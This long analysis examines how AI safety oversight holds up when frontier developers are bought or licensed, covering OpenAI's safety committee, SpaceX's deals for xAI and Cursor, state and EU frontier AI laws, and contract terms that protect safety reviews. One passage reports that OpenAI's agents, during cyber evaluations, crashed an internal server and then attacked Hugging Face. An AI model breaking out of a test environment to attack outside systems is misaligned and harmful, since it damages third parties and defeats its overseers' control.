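Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 about the SSC's work. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the SSC had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also caused a delay. He said that nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

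Kolter's testimony is the best evidence in any of these cases that a safety body has made a developer wait. No comparable account exists for DeepMind's Ethics Board or for OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft. Kolter testified under oath about events he knew first-hand, but he was describing his own committee, in a trial where OpenAI was a defendant and had an interest in appearing well governed.

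In his testimony, he did not say which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or whether this happened before or after the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the SSC, or that the delays were too short to cost the company much. A long halt to an important model just before a competitor's launch would be a harder test, but nobody has reported one. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the SSC has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra. It therefore presumably approved that model in September 2026.

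### Hugging Face and the limits of a release veto

A veto over releases could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were experimental and OpenAI was still testing them. Under paragraph 9, the SSC's remit also covers "model development and deployment", so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring during the tests, but only if it had known that something was wrong.

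There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within days. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the attack. That is a sensible role, but the SSC may also have to examine its own oversight.

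The same critics doubt that the SSC has the staff for this work. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

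Taylor's division of labour makes some sense, because the PBC has the researchers and the computers, and a second testing team would duplicate much of their work. But without staff of its own, the SSC has to rely on the people it supervises to tell it about problems. If the SSC really has no staff, the nonprofit could probably get some by asking under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, which requires the PBC to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

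The critics' other main complaint is that nearly the same people run both organisations. When they wrote their report, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so every other member of the SSC sat on both. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both boards in July. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. By the critics' count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Such ties make it harder for outsiders to trust that a director has considered only the mission, though they don't prove that anyone would vote for an unsafe release.

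OpenAI says the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", as Taylor wrote when the restructuring closed. Since the attack, the company has called it a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave. It announced its agreements with outside evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on the day California sued. One evaluator, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Published reports from these evaluators could give the SSC some of the independent evidence it seems to lack.

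### One year after the restructuring

Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this deadline on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Christiano helped develop a method of training language models on human feedback while he worked at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre to study whether AI models could threaten people.

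Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for someone joining OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

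*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical one-year review, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also suggests that OpenAI appointed him for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. The timing supports that suspicion, but his vote counts the same whatever the motive. He probably matters more on the SSC than on the full board, because he can question technical evidence in detail and has no duty to the PBC's shareholders. On a proposal to sell the company, however, he and Kolter would have only two of the 11 votes.

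Paragraph 17 also requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It appears not to have published one by mid-November 2026, although a report may have been overlooked. The critics want the reports to describe when the SSC has delayed or halted releases, what resources it has, and how managers inform it of incidents.

They also asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would continue after the company sells shares to the public. OpenAI aims to list its shares in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A listing would not necessarily end the SSC's authority, because the nonprofit could keep its Class N shares while the PBC sold ordinary ones. But it has not been established whether the contract contains a clause that ends or narrows the SSC's rights when the company lists. Investors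 also have reason to want an answer before they buy, because a committee that can halt a major release could affect the company's revenue.

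## SpaceX and xAI, and deals that take the staff and a licence

A buyer would struggle to take control of OpenAI's releases without the consent of its nonprofit. xAI, which develops the Grok models and chatbot, had no publicly known protection of this kind when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so he was effectively on both sides of the deal.

xAI had itself bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company described both mergers as deals "between entities under common control". This accounting term means that the same person or group controlled the companies before and after the deal. xAI became part of a much larger business, but the person at the top didn't change.

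### Who approves a Grok release

Musk founded xAI and ran it as chief executive, so he presumably had the final say on Grok releases before the acquisition. He is now SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He also owns most of the SpaceX shares that carry ten votes each, and the holders of those shares elect a majority of the board. SpaceX warned investors that he would be able to decide any matter needing shareholder approval. A director who wanted to delay a Grok model against his wishes would be opposing the person who can replace most of the board.

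It is not publicly known who below Musk approves a Grok release, or whether the acquisition changed this. In its warnings about Grok's output, SpaceX wrote that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, but may still miss problems before they arise. It did not say in those warnings who judges the test results or whether that person can stop a launch. It also did not mention a safety framework there or in its warning about integrating xAI. Omissions from a securities filing are weak evidence about a company's actual procedures.

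xAI had a safety framework before the deal. It published one in August 2025, after missing its own deadline in May. It is unclear whether SpaceX has changed it since. SpaceX can presumably do so as it likes, subject to the laws on frontier developers, which it listed among its business risks. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) names the EU's AI Act and the Californian and New York statutes.

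SpaceX was more specific about how Grok might harm its business. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, it told investors that some features, including a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, produce less reserved output. Satter, Wang and Dastin quote its disclosure of allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. SpaceX added that inquiries into such allegations could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". These passages show that management knew a badly judged release could be expensive, but not whether anyone reviewed the features before launch or objected to them.

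In June 2026, four months after acquiring xAI, SpaceX wrote that it was still putting in place a management team for its AI business, along with controls and procedures suited to a larger company, and that many of these steps were "not yet complete". The passage concerns the business in general, but the procedure for releasing models was probably unsettled too. xAI was also losing senior people. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, a shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's IPO filing left out the departure of xAI co-founders after the deal.

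SpaceX also has reasons to release models quickly. It told investors that use of the Grok app can fall when a competitor releases a new model. A safety pause would also be expensive, because SpaceX has cloud computing contracts that it cannot cancel and must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. All developers face some of this pressure, but SpaceX has no independent body known to be able to resist it.

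### Cursor and a supplier's right to leave

SpaceX's next AI purchase was Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia. SpaceX announced the deal in June 2026, days after its stock market debut. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX said it had already been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for a few months and would soon release it in both companies' coding tools.

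A joint project like this can give a buyer influence over a model before it owns the developer. Gun-jumping rules prohibit a buyer from taking over a company early, but two independent companies may normally collaborate on a product. SpaceX did not explain in its statement which company's safety review the joint model would go through, or what would happen if either company wanted to wait.

Cursor also sold access to models from other developers, including OpenAI. Its contract with OpenAI contained a change-of-control clause, which is common in supply contracts. Such a clause gives the supplier a limited time to decide whether to continue if somebody else gains control of the customer. If the supplier cancels, a notice period gives the customer time to find a replacement.

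SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it already had, but OpenAI would not supply any future ones. The next model due was Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical on cybersecurity a few days after the announcement.

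OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI. It also pointed to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers.

It is hard to tell how much of this was about safety. OpenAI wrote that it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure that an integration "provides for safety at scale", and that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra. But a company also has a commercial reason to stop a competitor from copying its models. Anthropic faced the same change of control and kept supplying its Claude models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Anthropic had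 a commercial interest too, since it was renting computing power from SpaceX.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, although three months earlier OpenAI had refused to give it any new model.

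OpenAI said the new agreement contains stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The protections are also unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether they would prevent another dispute. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

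The clause seems to have been useful to OpenAI in bargaining. The purchase gave OpenAI a right to leave, which it used before returning on terms it preferred. The effect of those terms on safety depends on wording that nobody outside the companies has seen.

OpenAI's right to cancel let it withdraw its own models from Cursor, but gave it no say over Grok or the model that SpaceX and Cursor were training together. Constantin notes that even after a full cutoff, developers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. The right would have been much less useful if Cursor had held its own copy of the models, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

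### Two purchases by chip makers

Two chip makers also agreed to buy AI companies in 2026. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, the model-hosting company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, and AMD is buying World Labs, which builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Neither deal is publicly known to include a promise about safety testing or model releases, although the full contracts may contain one. Hugging Face mostly distributes models that others have trained, so a promise about those models would matter more than a promise to test its own. A useful term would cover what the site does when a developer asks it to take down a dangerous model. World Labs trains its own models, so a promise to finish a safety review before release would make more sense there. AMD's detailed contract to buy ZT Systems is a poor guide to what AMD would promise an AI developer, because it concerned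 a server business.

### Taking the staff and a licence

In a full purchase such as SpaceX's, the developer's staff, contracts and policies all come under the new owner. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large company takes only the key staff and a licence, which separates the staff from the developer's contracts and policies. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the developer can keep using the technology and license it to others. The payment often goes largely to the developer's investors, who might otherwise object to losing the staff they had paid for.

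Microsoft made the best-known deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and put Suleyman in charge of a new consumer AI division. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained independent, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

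Google did something similar in July 2025 with Windsurf, which made a coding tool that competed with Cursor. For a reported $2.4 billion, it hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and obtained a non-exclusive licence. OpenAI had planned to buy the whole company, but that deal fell through. A few days after Google's deal, the start-up Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf, including the product and the brand.

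The Windsurf deal split release authority between two companies. Google's reviewers decide whether to release anything the former Windsurf researchers build at Google, while Cognition decides what happens to the Windsurf product. If a serious fault turned up in technology they both use, each company would have to decide separately whether to withdraw it.

Suppose a developer is five weeks into an eight-week safety review when its chief executive, its testers and 60 engineers leave for a large company, which also receives a copy of the model. The developer's framework requires the remaining three weeks of tests before release, but the developer may have nobody left who is qualified to run them. The large company can start its own review, but the developer owns the results of the first five weeks, so the testers may have to start again unless the licence covers those results. If the large company's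 rules are looser, it could finish its review and release the model while the developer's review is still incomplete.

The developer could prevent this with one clause in the licence that forbids any release until the developer has completed its own review. But the people best placed to ask for that clause are often the ones who are leaving, and they may already have a job offer from the licensee when they negotiate the licence.

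### What happened to Inflection's promises

In July 2023, eight months before the deal, Inflection, Microsoft, Google and four other companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments announced by the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models for dangers before release, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4.

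The deal did not transfer Inflection's promises to Microsoft. They stayed with Inflection, which had lost most of its staff and no longer planned to compete at the frontier. The promises covered only models beyond that frontier, which Inflection was unlikely to build, so they soon had little or nothing to apply to. Inflection did not need to break or withdraw its promise to test such models.

Suleyman and his colleagues had not made the promises as individuals, so they had no personal duty to keep them when they moved to Microsoft. There they came under Microsoft's own commitments, which had the same wording. Inflection had described its latest model as approaching GPT-4, so the testing promise probably didn't cover that model at either company.

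The public therefore lost very little on paper, but only because the company that hired the staff had signed the same commitments. xAI was not among the seven signatories, so if it had hired Inflection's researchers instead, they could have built a more powerful model that no White House commitment covered. The commitments were also very general, and a more specific promise, such as a minimum testing time or a veto for a named committee, would have been less likely to have an equivalent at the new employer.

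Expecting a company's safety promises to follow its staff seems more reasonable in a licence-and-hire deal than when individual researchers change jobs. Most of the team leaves together, with the right to use what they built, and the large company has negotiated and paid for the whole arrangement. It could negotiate over the promises in the same contract.

### Why competition review does not test safety promises

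The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, has been scrutinising these deals in 2026. It is concerned that large technology companies may use them to avoid merger review. The waiting period for large deals applies when a company buys shares or assets. Hiring people does not count as buying either, and a non-exclusive licence does not normally count as buying an asset, so the staff may start their new jobs before any official has examined the deal.

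In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring Inflection's team, together with the related agreements, amounted to a merger it could investigate, even though nobody had bought the company. It then cleared the merger because it did not expect the deal to harm competition. The review had no effect on Inflection's safety promises.

A competition authority asks whether a deal is likely to reduce competition substantially. Suppose a large company takes over a small developer with few customers and dissolves the developer's safety committee. If plenty of competitors remain, the authority has no reason to object. It might block a deal between two market leaders even if the buyer had promised to double the time spent on testing.

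Safety could come into the analysis if two developers were competing for customers by testing their models more carefully. A merger could remove that reason for careful testing, and an authority could treat this as a loss of quality. Even then, the authority would be examining the rivalry between the companies, and would not usually ask whether either had kept its published promises or who could stop a release after the deal.

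Stricter notification rules might still help a little, because a waiting period would give staff, customers and other officials time to ask questions before the team moved. But US merger notifications are confidential, so the public would not learn from them what the parties had agreed about safety. If the FTC found that a company had wrongly avoided review, it could seek a fine or try to undo the deal, though it would be difficult to put a testing team back together two years after its members had left.

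### A full purchase and a licence-and-hire deal compared

| | Full purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a release before the deal? | The developer's leaders and its board | The developer's leaders and its board |
| Who could stop one after it? | The buyer, through the directors it appoints | Each company, but only for its own products |
| Who could enforce the arrangement? | The sellers, if the buyer made them a promise | The developer, if the licence contains safety terms |
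| What happened when it was tested? | No public dispute over a Grok release is known | No public dispute over a release is known at Inflection or Windsurf |

After a full purchase, the buyer can rewrite the developer's safety framework, but the developer's contracts and legal duties normally remain in force. OpenAI could act against Cursor's new owner because the supply contract was still in force after the sale. After a licence-and-hire deal, the duties stay with a company that may no longer train frontier models, while its former staff train them elsewhere.

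Enforcement looks slightly better in a licence-and-hire deal than in a full purchase, because the developer still exists and could sue over a broken licence. But the developer may depend on the licence fee and have few people left who understand the model. Sellers in a full purchase do have a reason to watch the buyer if it still owes them an earn-out.

The deals also differ in how much warning they give. SpaceX announced its purchase of Cursor in June and completed it in mid-August, so staff and suppliers had about two months to respond. In a licence-and-hire deal, the staff can move as soon as the parties sign. Anyone who wants the new employer to finish a safety review, or to take over a published promise, has to get that into the contract before the deal is public.

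## What the law requires whoever owns the developer

A buyer and a developer can agree on almost any earn-out or board, but they can't waive the developer's legal duties to a government. If a law requires a safety report, the developer still has to publish it after a sale. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for frontier models. All four make it harder to skip a safety review in secret. But the state laws mostly hold a developer to rules it wrote itself, and a new owner can rewrite those rules.

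### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, such as a company that controls the developer. A start-up with $80 million in revenue would therefore probably become a large frontier developer on the day a big technology company bought it.

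A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, and how the developer weighs test results when deciding whether to release a model. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, before or when it releases the model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

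The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law would not cover a review of whether Grok's image tool can produce sexualised pictures of children.

No official has to approve the framework or the release, and there is no waiting period. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

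Licensing a model can count as deploying it. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a large developer today gave a licensee an unreleased model to build products with, as OpenAI did with Microsoft in 2022, it would probably have to publish its transparency report when it handed the model over. The definition does leave room for the developer to argue that the licensee was still evaluating the model.

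New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such prohibition and closely follows California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

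New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it files with the Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, when the model changes owner, or when the information materially changes. A private company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A share purchase would change that list, so it should require a renewal even if the buyer argues that the model still belongs to the same company. The statement doesn't cover safety tests or release authority, although the department can make rules that require more reporting.

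Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, according to the Daily Herald. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must file a similar ownership statement from 1 January 2027. They must also have a framework from 1 January 2028 and undergo an annual independent audit starting that year. Neither of the other two states requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

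The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. After a takeover, that copy could be the first public document to show that the head of safety had lost the power to stop a release, but it could appear many months after the release.

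### What the EU adds

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold.

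The Act requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, so a buyer can't remove these duties by editing a framework. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate the model, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

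A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to sending the EU's AI Office any new version of their framework within five business days, and a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. A buyer could withdraw the developer from the code, but would then have to demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way.

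The EU rules are still vague on the points that matter most in a takeover. They set no minimum number of weeks for testing and don't specify which committee must approve a release. The Commission would have to judge whether a new owner's framework was too loose, and it has had little time to establish how it will do so.

### A purchase on 1 March and a release on 1 April

Suppose a buyer completes its purchase of a large developer on 1 March 2027. The developer's framework requires six weeks of testing and lets the head of safety block a release. On the day of the purchase, the new owner replaces it with a framework that sets no minimum testing time and lets the head of safety only advise. The owner wants to release a new model worldwide on 1 April, after two weeks of tests.

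| | After the purchase | By the release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | New framework and justification by 31 March | Transparency report | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same, plus a renewed ownership statement | Transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois | Renewed ownership statement; framework duties start in 2028 | Possibly a transparency report, since that duty has no start date of its own | The same as New York |
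| EU | New framework to the AI Office by 8 March, if the developer signed the code | Model report to the AI Office, if the developer signed the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

If the owner meets these deadlines, the release probably breaks none of the state laws, although the old framework would have forbidden it. The public would learn of the looser rules by 31 March, one day before the release. If the owner changed the framework on 10 March instead, publication would not be due until 9 April, so the model could go on sale first. The transparency report would have to summarise the two weeks of tests, but it wouldn't have to mention that the old framework required six.

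The written justification gives the states some leverage. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the owner cited new research but its emails showed that it wanted to meet an earn-out deadline, an attorney general might have a case. An honest but weak justification would be enough, because no official has to find it convincing.

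Suppose the owner publishes neither the new framework nor the transparency report, and files its two ownership statements only on 1 April. California could seek up to $2 million for two violations, and New York up to $4 million. If the ownership statements were due in both states on the day of closing, filing them 31 days late would add $31,000 in each. The company would then pay up to about $6.1 million in fines, or 1.5% of the $400 million earn-out that its sellers would collect in the earlier example.

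The EU's penalty can be much larger. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Developers can also face liability beyond the state penalties, because SB 53 leaves other laws in place. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, relies on more general laws.

### Rewriting the rules, with or without a sale

A law that enforces a developer's own framework works well against a manager who skips a required step, but badly against an owner who first deletes that step from the framework. The ten compulsory subjects offer little protection, because the developer only has to describe its approach to each. For instance, it must address the use of outside testers but does not clearly have to promise to use any.

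This design is defensible because testing methods change quickly, and a legislature that had fixed them in 2025 might now be requiring obsolete tests. Publication also lets customers, staff and the press see a weaker framework. But embarrassment may not deter a buyer that expects to profit from an early launch, and the states could have required notice before a loosened rule took effect.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can narrow its legally enforceable promises without a change of owner. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The older *Preparedness Framework* stays in force as company policy. California can penalise a developer that fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI can now argue that this phrase covers only the newer document.

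OpenAI (2026) explained that the older document remains the "foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, while the newer one applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The two also differ in scope, since the older one doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold. Keeping them apart makes some sense, because companies would probably promise less if every voluntary promise could lead to a fine.

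Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down" version of the older one and lists four weaknesses. Comparing the documents mostly supports the critics:

- **Outside testing.** The older framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. Under the newer one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input.
- **The Safety Advisory Group.** The group judges thresholds and safeguards under the older framework. In the newer one, its recommendations inform OpenAI's written justification "as available and appropriate".
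- **Internal use.** The newer framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally "in some cases", chiefly where a model might evade oversight.
- **Halting development.** The critics note that the newer framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop developing a model at the Critical level. This is slightly overstated. OpenAI does make acceptable risk a condition for approving continued development, but it gives no explicit undertaking to stop.

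The newer framework is broader in other ways. Its threshold for harm is close to SB 53's and far lower than the older framework's. It also adds manipulation of the public and a wider category for loss of control, although OpenAI describes its work on both as largely exploratory. However, the newer framework commits OpenAI to less about each kind of harm.

How much this matters depends on how firm the older promises were. When OpenAI rewrote them in April 2025, its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, OpenAI gave up less than the dispute implies by keeping the framework separate from its legal duties.

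California might still be able to enforce the older framework indirectly. The newer framework refers to the older one on who approves a release, so the state could argue that this approval procedure is legally part of both. A false claim to have followed the older framework could also count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. No court appears to have considered either argument. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and no penalty is known to have followed.

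A buyer of OpenAI would also have to deal with the conditions that two attorneys general set in 2025, but no other developer is known to have similar conditions. At most companies, a new owner could publish a minimal framework for the regulators and quietly stop following the rest.

### Staff who report a skipped review

Outsiders will seldom know that a company skipped a review, so enforcement depends heavily on its staff to report it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. A developer may not sign or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report, so a confidentiality clause in a merger or severance agreement can't lawfully stop a tester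 from making one.

If the new owner dismisses the tester, the tester must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester even without the report. This rule helps testers after an acquisition, when the owner can easily use the merging of teams as an excuse for redundancies. A court can also award legal fees and order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal.

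The gap in the framework rules also creates a gap in this protection. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the framework requires a test and the company skips it, that is a violation, and the employee's report qualifies. If the new owner has already removed the test from the framework, the employee has to rely on the second ground, and the danger is hard to establish when nobody has run the test.

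Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must share these reports each quarter with their officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. After a full purchase, the directors will usually be the buyer's nominees, so a worried tester may do better to report to the attorney general.

Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to see a test cancelled, must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Illinois Act copies most of the SB 53 protections but omits the special burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on general employment law. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

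### Federal law and the White House accord

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of December 2026, no federal statute is known to have done so. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. A developer planning a sale in early 2027 should therefore assume that the state duties apply.

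California and New York also let their agencies accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents in place of their own. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

The nearest thing to a national rule is the accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The companies signed voluntarily, and Congress has not given the accord the force of law. Trump called it "morally binding". A buyer that dissolved a developer's committee the day after closing would be breaking the accord, but no regulator could fine it for doing so.

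A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might be liable for deceiving customers or investors, but it could avoid liability by announcing that it had withdrawn. The parties to a sale could make the accord's promises enforceable by writing them into their contract.

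## Contract terms that protect a safety review, and who can enforce them

The state laws allow a new owner to shorten a safety review if it publishes the shorter rules, but a contract can forbid the change. Sellers, investors and cautious buyers can choose from five main protective terms, and each has a likely way around it. The sample wording below does not come from any real deal.

### Five protective terms

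Before closing, the developer needs to be able to stop a model without asking the buyer.

> *Illustration:* "The developer may delay or withdraw a model, or pause its training, whenever its head of safety certifies in writing that the risk requires it. The developer does not need the buyer's consent to do so, and doing so does not breach this agreement."

This exception would have helped the seller that closed hotels during the pandemic without the buyer's consent. But most purchase contracts also let a buyer withdraw if the business suffers a "material adverse effect", meaning a severe and lasting loss of value. A buyer could argue that a six-month pause of the main model had this effect, even though the pause broke no promise. The parties should therefore exclude the consequences of a safety hold from that definition. They should also add the deadline extension that protects the sellers'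 earn-out.

After closing, the main danger is that the buyer rewrites the safety framework.

> For example, an acquisition agreement might say, "For three years after closing, the buyer will ensure that the developer follows the safety framework in Schedule 1. The buyer may tighten the framework at any time but may loosen it only with the safety committee's written approval."

The buyer could most easily avoid this promise by having its own laboratory train the next model, which may leave the developer with nothing to test. Google similarly moved the Streams app out of DeepMind. The promise should therefore cover any model that the buyer's group builds with the developer's staff or technology. A buyer with a large laboratory will resist such a broad definition. It will also resist being bound for a long period, with some justification, since testing methods from 2026 could be obsolete by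 2029.

The framework also needs someone other than the buyer's managers to apply it.

> *Illustration:* "No company in the buyer's group may release a covered model until the safety committee approves the release in writing. Each January the buyer will pay the committee $10 million, which the committee may spend as it sees fit on staff, outside tests and lawyers."

The committee needs its money in advance because an owner can stop paying during a dispute. It needs its own staff so that it doesn't depend on the people it supervises, as OpenAI's SSC may. A buyer could avoid the veto by calling a launch a limited test or by letting a licensee launch the model, so the contract should define "release" to include any use by people outside the buyer's group. The buyer could also send the test results the night before launch, so the committee's time to decide should start only when it has all of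 them.

A veto is worth little if the buyer can replace the people who hold it.

> *Illustration:* "The buyer may remove a committee member only if an independent arbitrator finds serious misconduct. The buyer may not add seats, and new eligibility rules apply only to future members."

The second sentence addresses the most likely way around the first. An owner that can't dismiss a member can change the rules on who may serve, as happened to Ben & Jerry's directors. An owner could also leave seats empty until the committee can't hold a valid vote, so the remaining members should have the power to fill them.

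Finally, someone outside the company should hear about changes before they happen.

> For example, a clause could read, "The buyer will give the outside trustee 30 days' written notice, with all material facts, before it changes the framework, the committee's powers or the ownership of a covered model. No change takes effect if the notice is incomplete."

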